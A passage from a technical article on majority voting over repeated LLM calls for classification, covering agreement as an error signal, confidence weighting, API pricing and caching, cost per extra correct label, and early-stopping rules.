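where both sums run over all items. The result depends on how many items have q near 0 compared with the number near 1, since both kinds nearly always produce unanimous votes. Agreement measures how strongly the model favours one label, whichever label that is.

A larger vote can expose more errors, but it also means more checking. With five samples, 757 items have a unanimous vote, and 97.7% of those are correct. Only 17 errors go undetected, but the other 243 items need checking.

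Extra samples help much less if the model is almost always wrong on its hard items. The hypothetical strong model from earlier had 950 items at q = 0.995 and 50 at q = 0.05. Three samples split on only 21 of its items, and checking those would find about 7 of its 50 errors. The other 43 errors have unanimous votes, and 39 still would with five samples. Unanimous votes are 95.6% correct, only slightly better than the 95.0% for all items. Two systems can therefore have almost the same accuracy on unanimous votes even if those votes include 37% of one system's errors and 86% of the other's.

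### How coarse is a score from three votes?

With two labels, three votes can produce only two agreement scores, 67% and 100%. With more labels, a three-way split adds a score of 33%. None of these is a good estimate of the model's probability of choosing a label. If the model is equally likely to choose either of two labels, all three samples still agree a quarter of the time. If it has a 70% chance of choosing one of them, all three agree 37% of the time.

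*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* gives a general bound. With at least 95% probability, the observed vote share from k samples lies within

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2k)

of the label's true probability. The margin is 0.78 for three samples, which rules out almost nothing, and it is still 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for 20. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 would take 185 samples. The formula is cautious and fewer samples would usually do, but three are far too few.

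An early medical study shows how much a small vote can conceal. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, asked GPT-4 each of 340 five-option questions seven times. All seven answers agreed on half of the questions, and 86.5% of those answers were correct. Six of the seven agreed on another 16%, where only 52.7% of the answers were correct. (That figure counts all seven answers to each question. The winning answer must have been correct on between 54% and 61% of these questions.)

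A single differing answer among seven was therefore a strong sign of a possible error, but it would often not appear in a sample of three. Three answers drawn at random from a six-to-one split all agree 57% of the time. With three samples instead of seven, about 65% of the questions would get unanimous answers, and roughly 79% of those answers would be correct.

Even a precisely measured vote share is not the probability that the label is correct. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, which used ten runs per question, agreement differed from accuracy by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. It is safer to separate items where all samples agree from items where they split, and measure each group's accuracy on labelled items, than to read vote shares of 67% and 100% as probabilities.

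### Evidence that agreement tracks correctness

Researchers have used agreement among a model's labels to find doubtful cases since at least 2023. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 repeat 27 yes/no labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a Cold War text concerned military matters. GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times at temperature 0.6. All the labels agreed for 85.1% of the texts, and accuracy on these was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest.

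That is a large difference, but most of the errors were probably still on consistent labels. Average accuracy across the 27 tasks was 85.5%. If accuracy was the same across all the texts pooled together, about 88% of the consistent labels were correct, compared with about 69% of the others. About two thirds of all errors would then be on texts that GPT-4 labeled the same way every time.

A later version of the study, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024), reports the same gap but describes at least five labels per text at temperature 0.7, so the exact settings are unclear. Pangakis and Wolken warn that labels can be inconsistent because the model is bad at the task, the text is ambiguous, or the temperature introduced arbitrary variation. Someone who reviews texts with split labels will therefore find some that have no clear answer.

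Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula compared how varied the samples were when the vote was right and when it was wrong. They pooled 7,200 four-option medical questions from all their models and counted how many different options appeared among the five samples.

| Different options among five samples | When the vote was right | When the vote was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One (all agree) | 15.3% | 0.7% |
| Two | 48.9% | 24.0% |
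| Three or four | 35.8% | 75.3% |
| Average number | 2.25 | 2.91 |

They conclude that one or two different options among the samples indicate reliable knowledge. The table supports this much better for one option than for two. If half of all the votes were right, a unanimous vote would be right about 96% of the time, but only 8% of the questions would have one. Votes with two different options would be right about 67% of the time, which is too low to accept without checking, because they include three-to-two splits as well as four-to-one splits.

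*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* uses the same three runs to compare taking a vote with answering only when all three agree. The trade-off between these methods also applies to classification, but the exact numbers don't, because the paper's agents answered open questions using search tools. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree: accuracy | All three agree: share of questions | Vote accuracy on the rest |
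|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Answering only when the samples agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but by only 1.2 for Gemini. The larger gains come from leaving out the harder questions, which made up 38 to 46% of the total for those three models, rather than from better answers. Most of the withheld answers were correct, including 73% of Claude's. The rule therefore suits a system that can send unanswered items elsewhere and in which a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one.

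A small classification study found a much better trade-off. In *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a model chose which of a company's data services could answer a user's question. The model received each of 179 questions in 15 different wordings, and the vote among its answers was right 92.7% of the time. The vote share was below 70% for 12 of the 13 wrong votes but only 19 of the 166 right ones, so checking those 31 questions would have found all but one of the errors. Thirteen errors are too few to establish a reliable threshold, and the votes came from rewordings rather than repeated samples of one prompt. Rewording may expose some errors that repeated sampling would miss, since a model can answer one phrasing wrongly every time and another correctly.

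### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

On hard questions, high agreement can mean very little. Bahuguna grouped the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond by vote share over 64 samples.

| Vote share of the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: vote correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Llama-3-8B: vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
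| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen was more accurate on the group of questions where its samples agreed most, but it still got almost half of them wrong. For Llama, agreement had no visible relation to accuracy. Its highest-agreement group scored worse than the others, but that group contains only 35 questions, so the difference may be due to chance. Llama's accuracy was also close to guessing, so there is little reason to expect agreement among its samples to indicate a correct answer.

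Bahuguna also tested whether agreement could identify which questions would benefit from a large vote, because a large vote lowered accuracy on most of them. The rule drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise it took a vote over 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as the 36.9% and 31.3% from always using 64. No other threshold did meaningfully better.

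This failure applies only to a rule that always returned an answer, so it doesn't show whether agreement is useful for deciding when to withhold one. If Qwen had answered only the 59 questions in its top group, its accuracy would have been 52.5% instead of 36.9%, but that is still too low to justify trusting the answers.

Larger models have the same problem. Ding gathered 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per vote at temperature 1.0. The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of wrong votes with at least 80% agreement.

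| Model | Accuracy of all votes | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the highest agreement among its samples, but its high-agreement votes were only four percentage points more accurate than its votes overall. A system that automatically accepted those high-agreement votes would be wrong nearly half the time. Asking the mini model for a chain of thought left agreement among its samples almost unchanged but made its high-agreement votes more accurate.

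The students did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and the mini model on 48 questions, with fixed versions and one prompt. Both models scored 48%, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more, with an average vote share of 89% compared with 82% for the mini model.

Different prompts often led to the same mistakes. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1's samples had at least 80% agreement and were mostly wrong for every student who tried the question. Part of the agreement came from a preference for answers in certain positions, which Ding detected by shuffling the options. Repeated calls with the options in a fixed order cannot reveal it.

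Zhang and colleagues asked why samples agree so strongly when the vote is wrong. Each question may have a wrong option that every sample is independently likely to choose, or the samples in a vote may share something else that makes them err together. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers estimated the model's preferences on each question from other votes on the same question, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and compared the agreement in simulated wrong votes with the agreement in real ones.

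On GPQA Diamond, attractive wrong options accounted for 81 to 93% of the agreement in Ding's data. Zhang and colleagues then ran five open models themselves, using one fixed prompt and four votes of 32 samples per question. The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. The unexplained agreement in the GPT-4.1 data may come from the students' different prompts, since votes under one prompt only partly predict preferences under another.

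These results support the earlier calculations' assumption that every call draws independently from the same answer probabilities for an item. It is still unknown why the model tends to choose the wrong options.

GPQA Diamond is an unfavourable test, because its wrong options were written to be plausible and these models got about half the questions wrong. On an easier task, most unanimous votes would be right because most answers are, but agreement could still hide a large share of the errors. Bahuguna cites work by a different Zhang and colleagues (2026) on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. 60% of their wrong answers stayed the same in at least 80% of rewordings. Rewording therefore does not always expose errors as well as it did for Rajamohan's team.

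### Token probabilities and stated confidence

If a provider returns token probabilities, a single call can also supply a confidence score. When the label is one token and the model gives it without reasoning first, repeated sampling is unnecessary because the vote share only estimates the same probability. Pangakis and Wolken suggest that token probabilities could replace their repeated labels.

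When the model writes a chain of thought before answering, the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning it has just written, while the vote share also reflects the chance that different reasoning would have led to another label.

Bahuguna measured certainty at the final token in 12,672 responses by Qwen2.5-7B, comparing the log-probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in responses that disagreed with the majority, the odds in favour of the chosen letter were typically at least 780 million to one.

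The small remaining differences in token probability could help slightly in choosing which questions to check, but not in choosing between two samples that disagree. Across the whole test, 82.0% of correct responses and 76.2% of incorrect ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. Among responses to the same question, Bahuguna detected no tendency for correct ones to pass that mark more often than incorrect ones.

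Averaging uncertainty over the whole response did not work either. Bahuguna tested a rule based on token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The rule accepted the most common answer among four samples if their average entropy was low, and otherwise took a vote over 64. Its score was within 0.1 points of always using 64. The responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average entropy mainly measured how predictable the prose was.

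These failures come from one or two small models on one hard test. Bahuguna notes that Kumaran (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 from adjusted token probabilities, with a single answer per question. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agreement scores in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* had a similar AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78, but on different tasks and with ten runs per question.

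A system can also ask the model how confident it is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that agreement over five runs predicted errors better than the model's confidence ratings from 0 to 100. This held for all three models tested, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement and 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and found that none was clearly best, but the test used only 50 GPQA questions, too few to separate the three.

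### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote adds up the confidence of the samples that chose each label, instead of counting them equally. If sample i chose label a_i with confidence w_i, the winner is the label a with the largest total

Σ w_i, summed over the samples with a_i = a

With two labels and three samples, weighting the votes often cannot change the result. Suppose w_i is the probability the model gave to the label chosen in sample i, and that each sample chose the more probable label. Each weight is then between 0.5 and 1. If two samples agree, their combined weight is at least 1, while the third sample's weight is at most 1, so the third can at best tie.

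Other weights can let a single dissenting sample win. If w_i is the logarithm of the odds implied by sample i's confidence, a dissenter with 99% confidence has a weight of 4.6, while two opponents with 70% confidence have a combined weight of 1.7. This rule helps only if the more confident sample is more likely to be right about the same item. Qwen's final-token probabilities did not meet that condition, and on PaLM-540B, Wang and colleagues found that weighting by response probability did no better than equal votes. Whether weighting helps may depend on the confidence signal. Bahuguna, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), who proposed a weighted method called Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, found that every signal they tested could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question to some degree.

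## What do three calls cost, and what is a small gain worth?

Three calls usually cost three times as much as one, but on some tasks they cost only 50% more. Whether the extra money is worth spending depends on how many more labels are correct and how much each wrong label costs the user.

### What goes into the bill

Providers usually charge by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher price for output (everything the model writes). The cost of one call is

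cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for high-volume tasks such as classification. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, costs $2 and $10. A call with 250 tokens of input and 150 of output costs $0.0001 on Haiku and $0.002 on Sonnet.

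The output often includes reasoning that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Haiku can reason before it answers even when the user hasn't asked it to, and the reasoning counts towards the output token limit. A lower "effort" setting reduces the reasoning, and the model may then skip it on simple requests. Users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. A one-word label can therefore come with hundreds of tokens of reasoning. If the output limit is too low, the response can end before the label appears, and the user pays for a call that produces no vote.

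A small model that reasons before answering can cost more to run than a large one. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports the cost of running twelve models on 3,076 medical questions with fixed answer options. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has nine billion parameters, used 17.6 million tokens, about three times as many as most of the others. It cost $2.78, while Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, cost $2.28. All the models received the same prompts, so most of the difference in token use must come from their output.

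The "three times the cost" figure also holds only if the single call would have included reasoning. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a direct answer takes about 20 output tokens and a chain of thought about 200. They also estimate that one chain costs about three times as much as a direct answer, and five votes about 15 times as much. Three votes would then cost about nine times as much.

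If the program sends all three calls at once, waiting time grows more slowly than cost because the user waits only for the slowest call. But slow responses become more common. If 5% of individual calls take longer than two seconds, about 14% of three-call batches will too.

### When three answers cost less than three times as much

The three prompts in a vote are identical, so a provider can process the prompt once and reuse the work. OpenAI's `n` setting returns up to 128 answers to one prompt, and OpenAI charges for the tokens generated in all of them. A user in the forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?* says the customer pays for the prompt only once, though this is not an official statement. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

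Anthropic offers prompt caching, which stores a processed prompt and charges less for reusing it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price on Haiku 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The prompt must contain at least 512 tokens on the newest models. The stored copy becomes available only once the first response starts, so three calls sent at the same moment can't use it. To save money, the program has to send one call, wait for its response to begin, and then send the other two.

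The table applies Haiku's prices to four tasks. In the third and fourth, the vote uses caching but the single call does not, because it has nothing to reuse.

| Task | Output per call | One call, 1,000 items | Three calls, 1,000 items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 300 tokens | 500 tokens | $0.28 | $0.84 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 tokens of instructions, already cached, and a message of 100 tokens | 10 tokens | $0.055 | $0.165 | 3.0 |
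| A different document of 4,000 tokens each time | 10 tokens | $0.41 | $0.60 | 1.5 |
| A different document of 4,000 tokens each time | 500 tokens | $0.65 | $1.33 | 2.0 |

Caching makes voting relatively cheaper only when the long part of the prompt is the item itself, such as a contract or a medical record. If the long part is instructions that stay the same for every item, a system that makes one call per item can cache them too, so voting still costs three times as much.

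If a provider charged for the prompt only once and kept token prices the same, three short labels for the 4,000-token document would cost 2% more than one. But voting is least likely to help with such short answers, since a model that writes ten tokens has done no visible reasoning. With 500 tokens of reasoning added to each answer, three answers would cost 1.8 times as much as one.

A batch discount does not change how much three calls cost relative to one. Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in batches that do not need an immediate answer, and this discount combines with caching. A user who can wait gets three calls for 1.5 times the price of one immediate call, but a single call sent in a batch would also be half price.

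### Many current models no longer accept a temperature

Much of the research on voting compares samples at a chosen temperature with one greedy answer, but users of many current models can't set up either. Anthropic tells users of Haiku 5.5 to leave the temperature out of their requests, and says that any temperature other than the default produces an error on Claude Sonnet 5. Some older models are less restrictive. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 still refer to requests that set a temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

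Services can handle the same request differently. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores a temperature sent to Sonnet 5. A researcher could set the temperature to 0, receive no error, and wrongly describe the result as greedy decoding.

OpenAI's rules also vary. Users report in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that its reasoning models generally reject such settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is set to "none".

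Voting still works without a temperature setting as long as repeated calls at the default give varying answers. It may even be more useful in that case for prompts that ask only for a label. In the earlier 1,000-item example, one greedy call did as well as a three-sample vote. But if the service offers neither greedy decoding nor token probabilities, the alternative to voting is one random sample, and the vote scores 1.5 points higher than that.

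Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 might decline requests to write its reasoning in the response, which further complicates getting varied reasoning. Users should rely on the model's built-in reasoning instead. The same text also takes about 30% more tokens than on Haiku 4.5, so old cost estimates will be too low if users update only the price per token.

### The price of one more correct label

The extra cost of voting and its gain in accuracy combine into a single figure, the price of one more correct label:

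price per extra correct label = extra cost per item / voting gain

where the gain is a fraction, so 1.5 points is 0.015. If each of K calls costs c, the extra cost per item is (K − 1)c.

In the 1,000-item example, suppose a call costs $0.002. One call per item costs $2, and three cost $6. The extra $4 yields about 15 more correct labels, or roughly $0.27 for each additional correct label. The table shows how the cost per additional correct label changes for three votes.

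| Voting gain | $0.0001 a call | $0.002 a call | $0.02 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | $0.10 | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| 1 point | $0.02 | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| 1.5 points | $0.013 | $0.27 | $2.67 |
| 3 points | $0.007 | $0.13 | $1.33 |

A small error in the measured gain can greatly change the price of each extra correct label. At $0.002 a call, each one costs $0.16 if the gain is 2.5 points and $0.80 if it is 0.5 points. If the true gain is zero, the extra calls add no correct labels on average.

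Each further pair of calls needs its own calculation. Going from three votes to five in the example costs another $4 but adds only about 0.9 correct labels, or about $4.50 per additional correct label. The average over all four extra calls is about $0.50 per label, which hides how little the last two add for their cost.

Voting is worthwhile if correcting an error is worth more than the price of an extra correct label. By this rule, voting is worthwhile for one use of the same example but not for another.

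Suppose a company tags product reviews by topic for a monthly chart, and each wrong tag costs it about $0.05. Avoiding fifteen errors saves $0.75, but the extra calls cost $4. To break even, voting would have to raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, far more than it does in most classification tasks.

Now suppose that a wrong label sends a customer's message to the wrong department, and correcting the mistake costs $6 in staff time. Fifteen fewer errors are worth $90, so voting saves $86 after the cost of the calls. Even a gain of 0.07 points, which is less than one label in 1,000, would pay for the calls. When errors are this expensive, the decision depends mainly on whether voting improves accuracy at all.

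If an employee earns $20 an hour and needs 30 seconds per message, each human check costs about $0.17. Checking the 173 items on which the three samples disagreed would cost $29 and correct about 64 more errors, or $0.45 per error. For the misdirected messages, these checks are worth paying for in addition to the vote, but neither the checks nor the vote is worth the money for the review tags.

### When one kind of error costs more

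The break-even rule counts all errors equally, but in many two-label tasks one kind of error is more serious than the other. A false negative misses something that is there, such as a complaint, and a false positive reports something that isn't. Voting can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the number of more serious ones.

In this version of the 1,000-item example, the 100 items with q = 0.3 are politely worded complaints, which the model usually overlooks. The other 900 are not complaints. A missed complaint costs $6 and a false alarm costs $0.50. The table compares one call with two ways of using three calls. The last column includes the cost of the calls, at $0.002 each.

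| Rule for labelling a message "complaint" | Missed complaints | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call says so | 70 | 46 | 88.4% | $445 |
| At least two of three calls say so | 78 | 23 | 89.9% | $488 |
| At least one of three calls says so | 34 | 113 | 85.3% | $268 |

The majority vote has the highest accuracy and the highest cost. It removes about 23 false alarms, which saves less than $12, but misses eight more complaints, which costs about $50.

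If one "complaint" answer out of three is enough to assign that label, accuracy falls by three points but the total cost drops by 40% compared with one call. This rule keeps the occasional correct answers that a majority vote discards. It would become more expensive than a single call only if a false alarm cost more than about $3.20.

The reverse also holds. If false alarms cost $6 and missed complaints $0.50, the majority vote is better than one call by about $132. The net gain in accuracy is the same 1.5 points in both cases, so it can't tell a user whether to vote. The user needs separate counts of false positives and false negatives, each multiplied by its own cost:

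saving = false negatives avoided × their cost + false positives avoided × their cost − cost of the extra calls

A negative number of errors avoided means that voting added errors of that kind.

### One longer answer instead of five votes

The same money can also be spent on longer reasoning in a single answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested this on their medical questions. If the model stopped reasoning too soon, a program sent its reasoning back with an instruction to continue, until the total reached a minimum length. The table compares the accuracy of their five-sample votes with the accuracy of single answers at minimum lengths of 1,024 and 128 tokens.

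| Model | MIRAGE, no text: five votes | MIRAGE, no text: 1,024 tokens | PubMedQA, with abstract: five votes | PubMedQA, with abstract: 1,024 tokens | PubMedQA, with abstract: 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 76.9 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 61.2 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 61.3 | 72.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 49.2 | 50.6 | 74.3 | 63.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 4B | 41.7 | 49.1 | 70.1 | 65.3 | 76.0 |
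| Gemma 1B | 27.3 | 46.2 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 67.3 |

The longer answer beat the five votes for every model when the prompt had no supporting text, but lost to them for every model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. With the abstract, MedGemma 27B did best with one ordinary chain of thought, which scored 77.4%.

The reversal probably occurs because long reasoning gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. When MedGemma 4B had the abstract, 13.2% of its initially correct answers became wrong as it continued reasoning. For MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE, where longer reasoning helped, the figure was 1.8%. The models and tasks both differ, so the difference cannot be attributed to the abstract alone.

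The researchers estimate that the longer answer used about 1,840 tokens per question, compared with 1,500 for five votes. It was also slower, at about 52 seconds on the 27B model, because each continuation can start only after the previous one finishes. Five votes generated in parallel would take about nine seconds.

The 128-token version is a stronger alternative to voting. With the abstract, it scored higher than five votes for all five models while using about a third of the tokens. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but a user who can get the same accuracy for about a third of the money has no reason to use voting. The votes again ran at a higher temperature, which may explain part of the difference.

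Both methods mattered less than giving the model the right text. Supplying the abstract raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy on PubMedQA from 43.3% to 74.7% when the model answered directly. The researchers estimated that searching for such text would cost about $0.0001 per question for a system that handles 20 million questions a year, not counting the extra input tokens. But they always supplied the correct abstract, and a real search would sometimes find the wrong one.

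### A better model or several models

Nananukul and Kejriwal report enough cost data to calculate the price of an extra correct answer from a better model. They asked each of twelve models every medical question once and also took votes across models, which is ensembling rather than self-consistency voting. The best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 88.3%. A vote of all twelve cost 10.2 times as much and scored 88.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable.

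The table shows what each change would cost over all 3,076 questions.

| Change | Extra cost | Extra correct answers | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.68 | 665 | $0.001 |
| From DeepSeek V4 Flash to Qwen 3.7 Plus | $5.08 | 46 | $0.11 |
| From Qwen 3.7 Plus to the best group of four models | $12.43 | about 33 | about $0.38 |
| From Qwen 3.7 Plus to a vote of all twelve | $54.68 | about −10 | none |

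Replacing a poor model costs a tenth of a cent per extra correct answer, by far the lowest cost in the table. The group of four looks better here than it would in practice, because the researchers chose it for scoring highest on these same questions.

The study did not test repeated calls to one model, but its prices can be used to estimate the gain they would need. Two extra calls per question to DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost $1.68 in total. Switching to Qwen 3.7 Plus costs $0.11 per additional correct answer. To match that, voting would have to correct 15 more answers than it made wrong, a gain of half a percentage point. That is well within the range other studies have measured, so voting on a cheap model could compete with switching to an expensive one.

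Two studies of open-answer mathematics give stronger evidence for using the better model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) took a vote over 16 answers from one model to each of 150 competition problems. A different model then answered each problem eight times, and if enough of those answers agreed on an alternative, it could replace the voted answer.

DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 69.6% by itself. Adding answers from the stronger Qwen3-30B raised the score to 83.6% when five matching answers were enough to replace DeepSeek's vote. But Qwen's eight answers alone scored 84.0%, so DeepSeek's 16 answers added cost and no accuracy. No combination was clearly better than Qwen alone. The same can happen with labels, but the size of the effect may differ.

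Nitarach compared models in AIMO 3, a competition in which a program has five hours on one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With eight votes per problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 problems on average, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0. Changes to the prompt moved the larger model's score by only about two problems in either direction.

Extra votes did not close the gap. In the only run with 32 votes per problem, the smaller model's score fell to 26, while the larger model solved 36 with only three votes. The smaller model's score fell because of the time limit rather than voting itself, since more attempts had to share the same time and the accuracy of each dropped from 61% to 52%. Short labels need far less computing time, but the same trade-off arises on any hardware already working at full capacity.

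Several calls to a smaller model can be a better buy than one call to a larger model. In Niimi's test on restaurant reviews, five runs of a medium-sized model matched the accuracy of one run of a larger model in less than half the time. Current prices can favour the smaller model even more. For the call with 250 input and 150 output tokens, two more calls to Haiku 5.5 cost $0.0002, while using a single Sonnet 5.5 call instead adds $0.0019. If voting gained one point, Sonnet would have to gain 9.5 points to match its cost per extra correct label.

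But the lowest price per label isn't always the best choice. Suppose three Haiku votes gain one percentage point of accuracy over a single Haiku call, and one Sonnet call gains three. Sonnet then gets 20 more labels right per 1,000 items than the vote does, for an extra $1.70, or $0.085 per additional correct label. That is worth paying for a user who loses $6 on every error, but a user who loses $0.05 is better off with the vote.

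## Can the extra calls be limited to the items that need them?

Yes, because most items don't need them. In the 1,000-item example, the first two samples agree on 885 items, so a third call cannot change the vote on those. Stopping before the result is certain or skipping the vote on some items saves more calls, but the final label may then differ from the full vote's.

### Stopping when the result is certain

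For a vote of three, a program can make two calls, compare the labels, and make the third call only if they differ. Two matching labels have already won, however many labels the task has. The cost is therefore

calls per item = 2 + disagreement rate

where the disagreement rate is the share of items on which two sampled answers differ. In the example this is 11.5%, so the vote costs 2.12 calls per item instead of 3. Accuracy is still 89.9%, and at $0.002 a call the price of each extra correct label falls from $0.27 to $0.15.

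The number of calls can be this low on real tasks too. In Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching's study, GPT-4's repeated labels all agreed for 85.1% of the texts, so the disagreement rate was at most 14.9% and a three-way vote would have needed at most 2.15 calls per text.

In a vote of five with two labels, the program stops once one label has three votes. In the example, 827 items need three calls, 118 need four and 55 need all five, for an average of 3.23.

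With more labels, the general rule in *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) is to stop when the leader's margin over every other label is larger than the number of calls left, or equal to it if the tie rule favours the leader. If four of five votes have split two, one and one, the leader is one vote ahead with one call left. Another label could still tie, so the fifth call matters unless ties go to the leader.

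Li and Li prove that no rule can stop earlier and still guarantee the result of the full vote. They also prove that such a rule never saves more than half of the calls. For large votes, the share saved on an item approaches

m / (1 + m)

where m is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most common labels. If these are 90% and 10%, the saving approaches 44%. If they are 50% and 40%, it approaches only 9%. In a replay of stored answers to MMLU-Pro, the ten-option knowledge test, the rule saved 28% of the calls in a 16-sample vote by five small open models. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, whose answers were more consistent, it saved 39%.

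Stopping early can make users wait longer, because some calls have to follow others. With three votes the delay is small, because the first two calls can run at the same time and only items on which they disagree need a third. The delay is longer with larger votes. Li and Li found that sending all 16 calls at once was faster than any stopping rule they timed, although it saved no calls.

Agreement between two samples is also weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement among three. In the example, 93.4% of labels are correct when two samples agree, compared with 95.5% when three agree. A third sample would have differed from the first two on 58 of the 885 items that the program accepted after two.

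The stopping rule depends on the voting rule. If the shop labels a message "complaint" when at least one of three calls returns that label, the program can stop at the first "complaint", but after two answers of "not complaint" it still has to make the third call. Since most messages in the example are not complaints, the program makes an average of 2.79 calls per message, hardly fewer than three.

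### Stopping when the result is nearly certain

Larger savings are possible if the user accepts a small chance of a different result. Most current methods build on Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. After each sample, count the votes for the two leading labels, n₁ and n₂.
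2. Calculate the probability that the second label is really the more common of the two.
3. Stop if that probability is below a limit, such as 5%, or if the calls have run out.

The calculation starts by treating every possible split between the two labels as equally likely, and then updates on the votes:

P(second label is more common) = ∫ Beta(x; n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1) dx, for x from 0 to 1/2

If every vote is for the same label, this probability is 1/8 after two samples, 1/16 after three and 1/32 after four. A 5% limit therefore requires four matching votes, or six against one if one vote differs.

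Early-stopping self-consistency, from 2024, uses a simpler test. The program draws samples in small groups, such as four at a time, and stops when all the answers in one group match. If no group matches, it takes an ordinary vote at the end. Feng and colleagues point out that the matching group's answer is not always the most common one overall. If three groups each split three to one for "complaint" and the fourth is unanimous for "not complaint", the program returns "not complaint", even though "complaint" leads by nine votes to seven.

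Neither method is useful for a budget of three calls per item, because with these settings both need at least four. In the 1,000-item example, stopping when two samples agree takes an average of 2.12 calls per item and comes within 0.1 points of the best accuracy voting can reach.

Bayesian stopping can use fewer samples by drawing on what the model did with similar questions in the past. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give a simple rule for two labels. If the model is known to choose its more common label with probability p, the lead needed for a chance of error of at most δ is

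log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(p / (1 − p)), rounded up

For 95% certainty, the leading answer must be four votes ahead if p is 0.7 and two ahead if p is 0.9. If p is 0.98, it only needs to be one ahead, so a single sample is enough.

Because p differs between items, the program uses the range of values seen in past data. With more than two labels, it counts the votes for the top two separately and combines the rest. The researchers prove that, when the probabilities are known, this shortcut needs no more samples than the full calculation as the required certainty approaches 100%.

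The method was tested on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, by drawing repeatedly from 40 stored answers to each question. The table shows results at 95% certainty, with past data from other questions in the same test.

| Model | Adaptive-Consistency: samples | Adaptive-Consistency: accuracy | Bayesian stopping: samples | Bayesian stopping: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5.28 | 87.2% | 1.00 | 86.3% |
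| GPT-4o mini | 5.10 | 86.0% | 1.00 | 85.5% |
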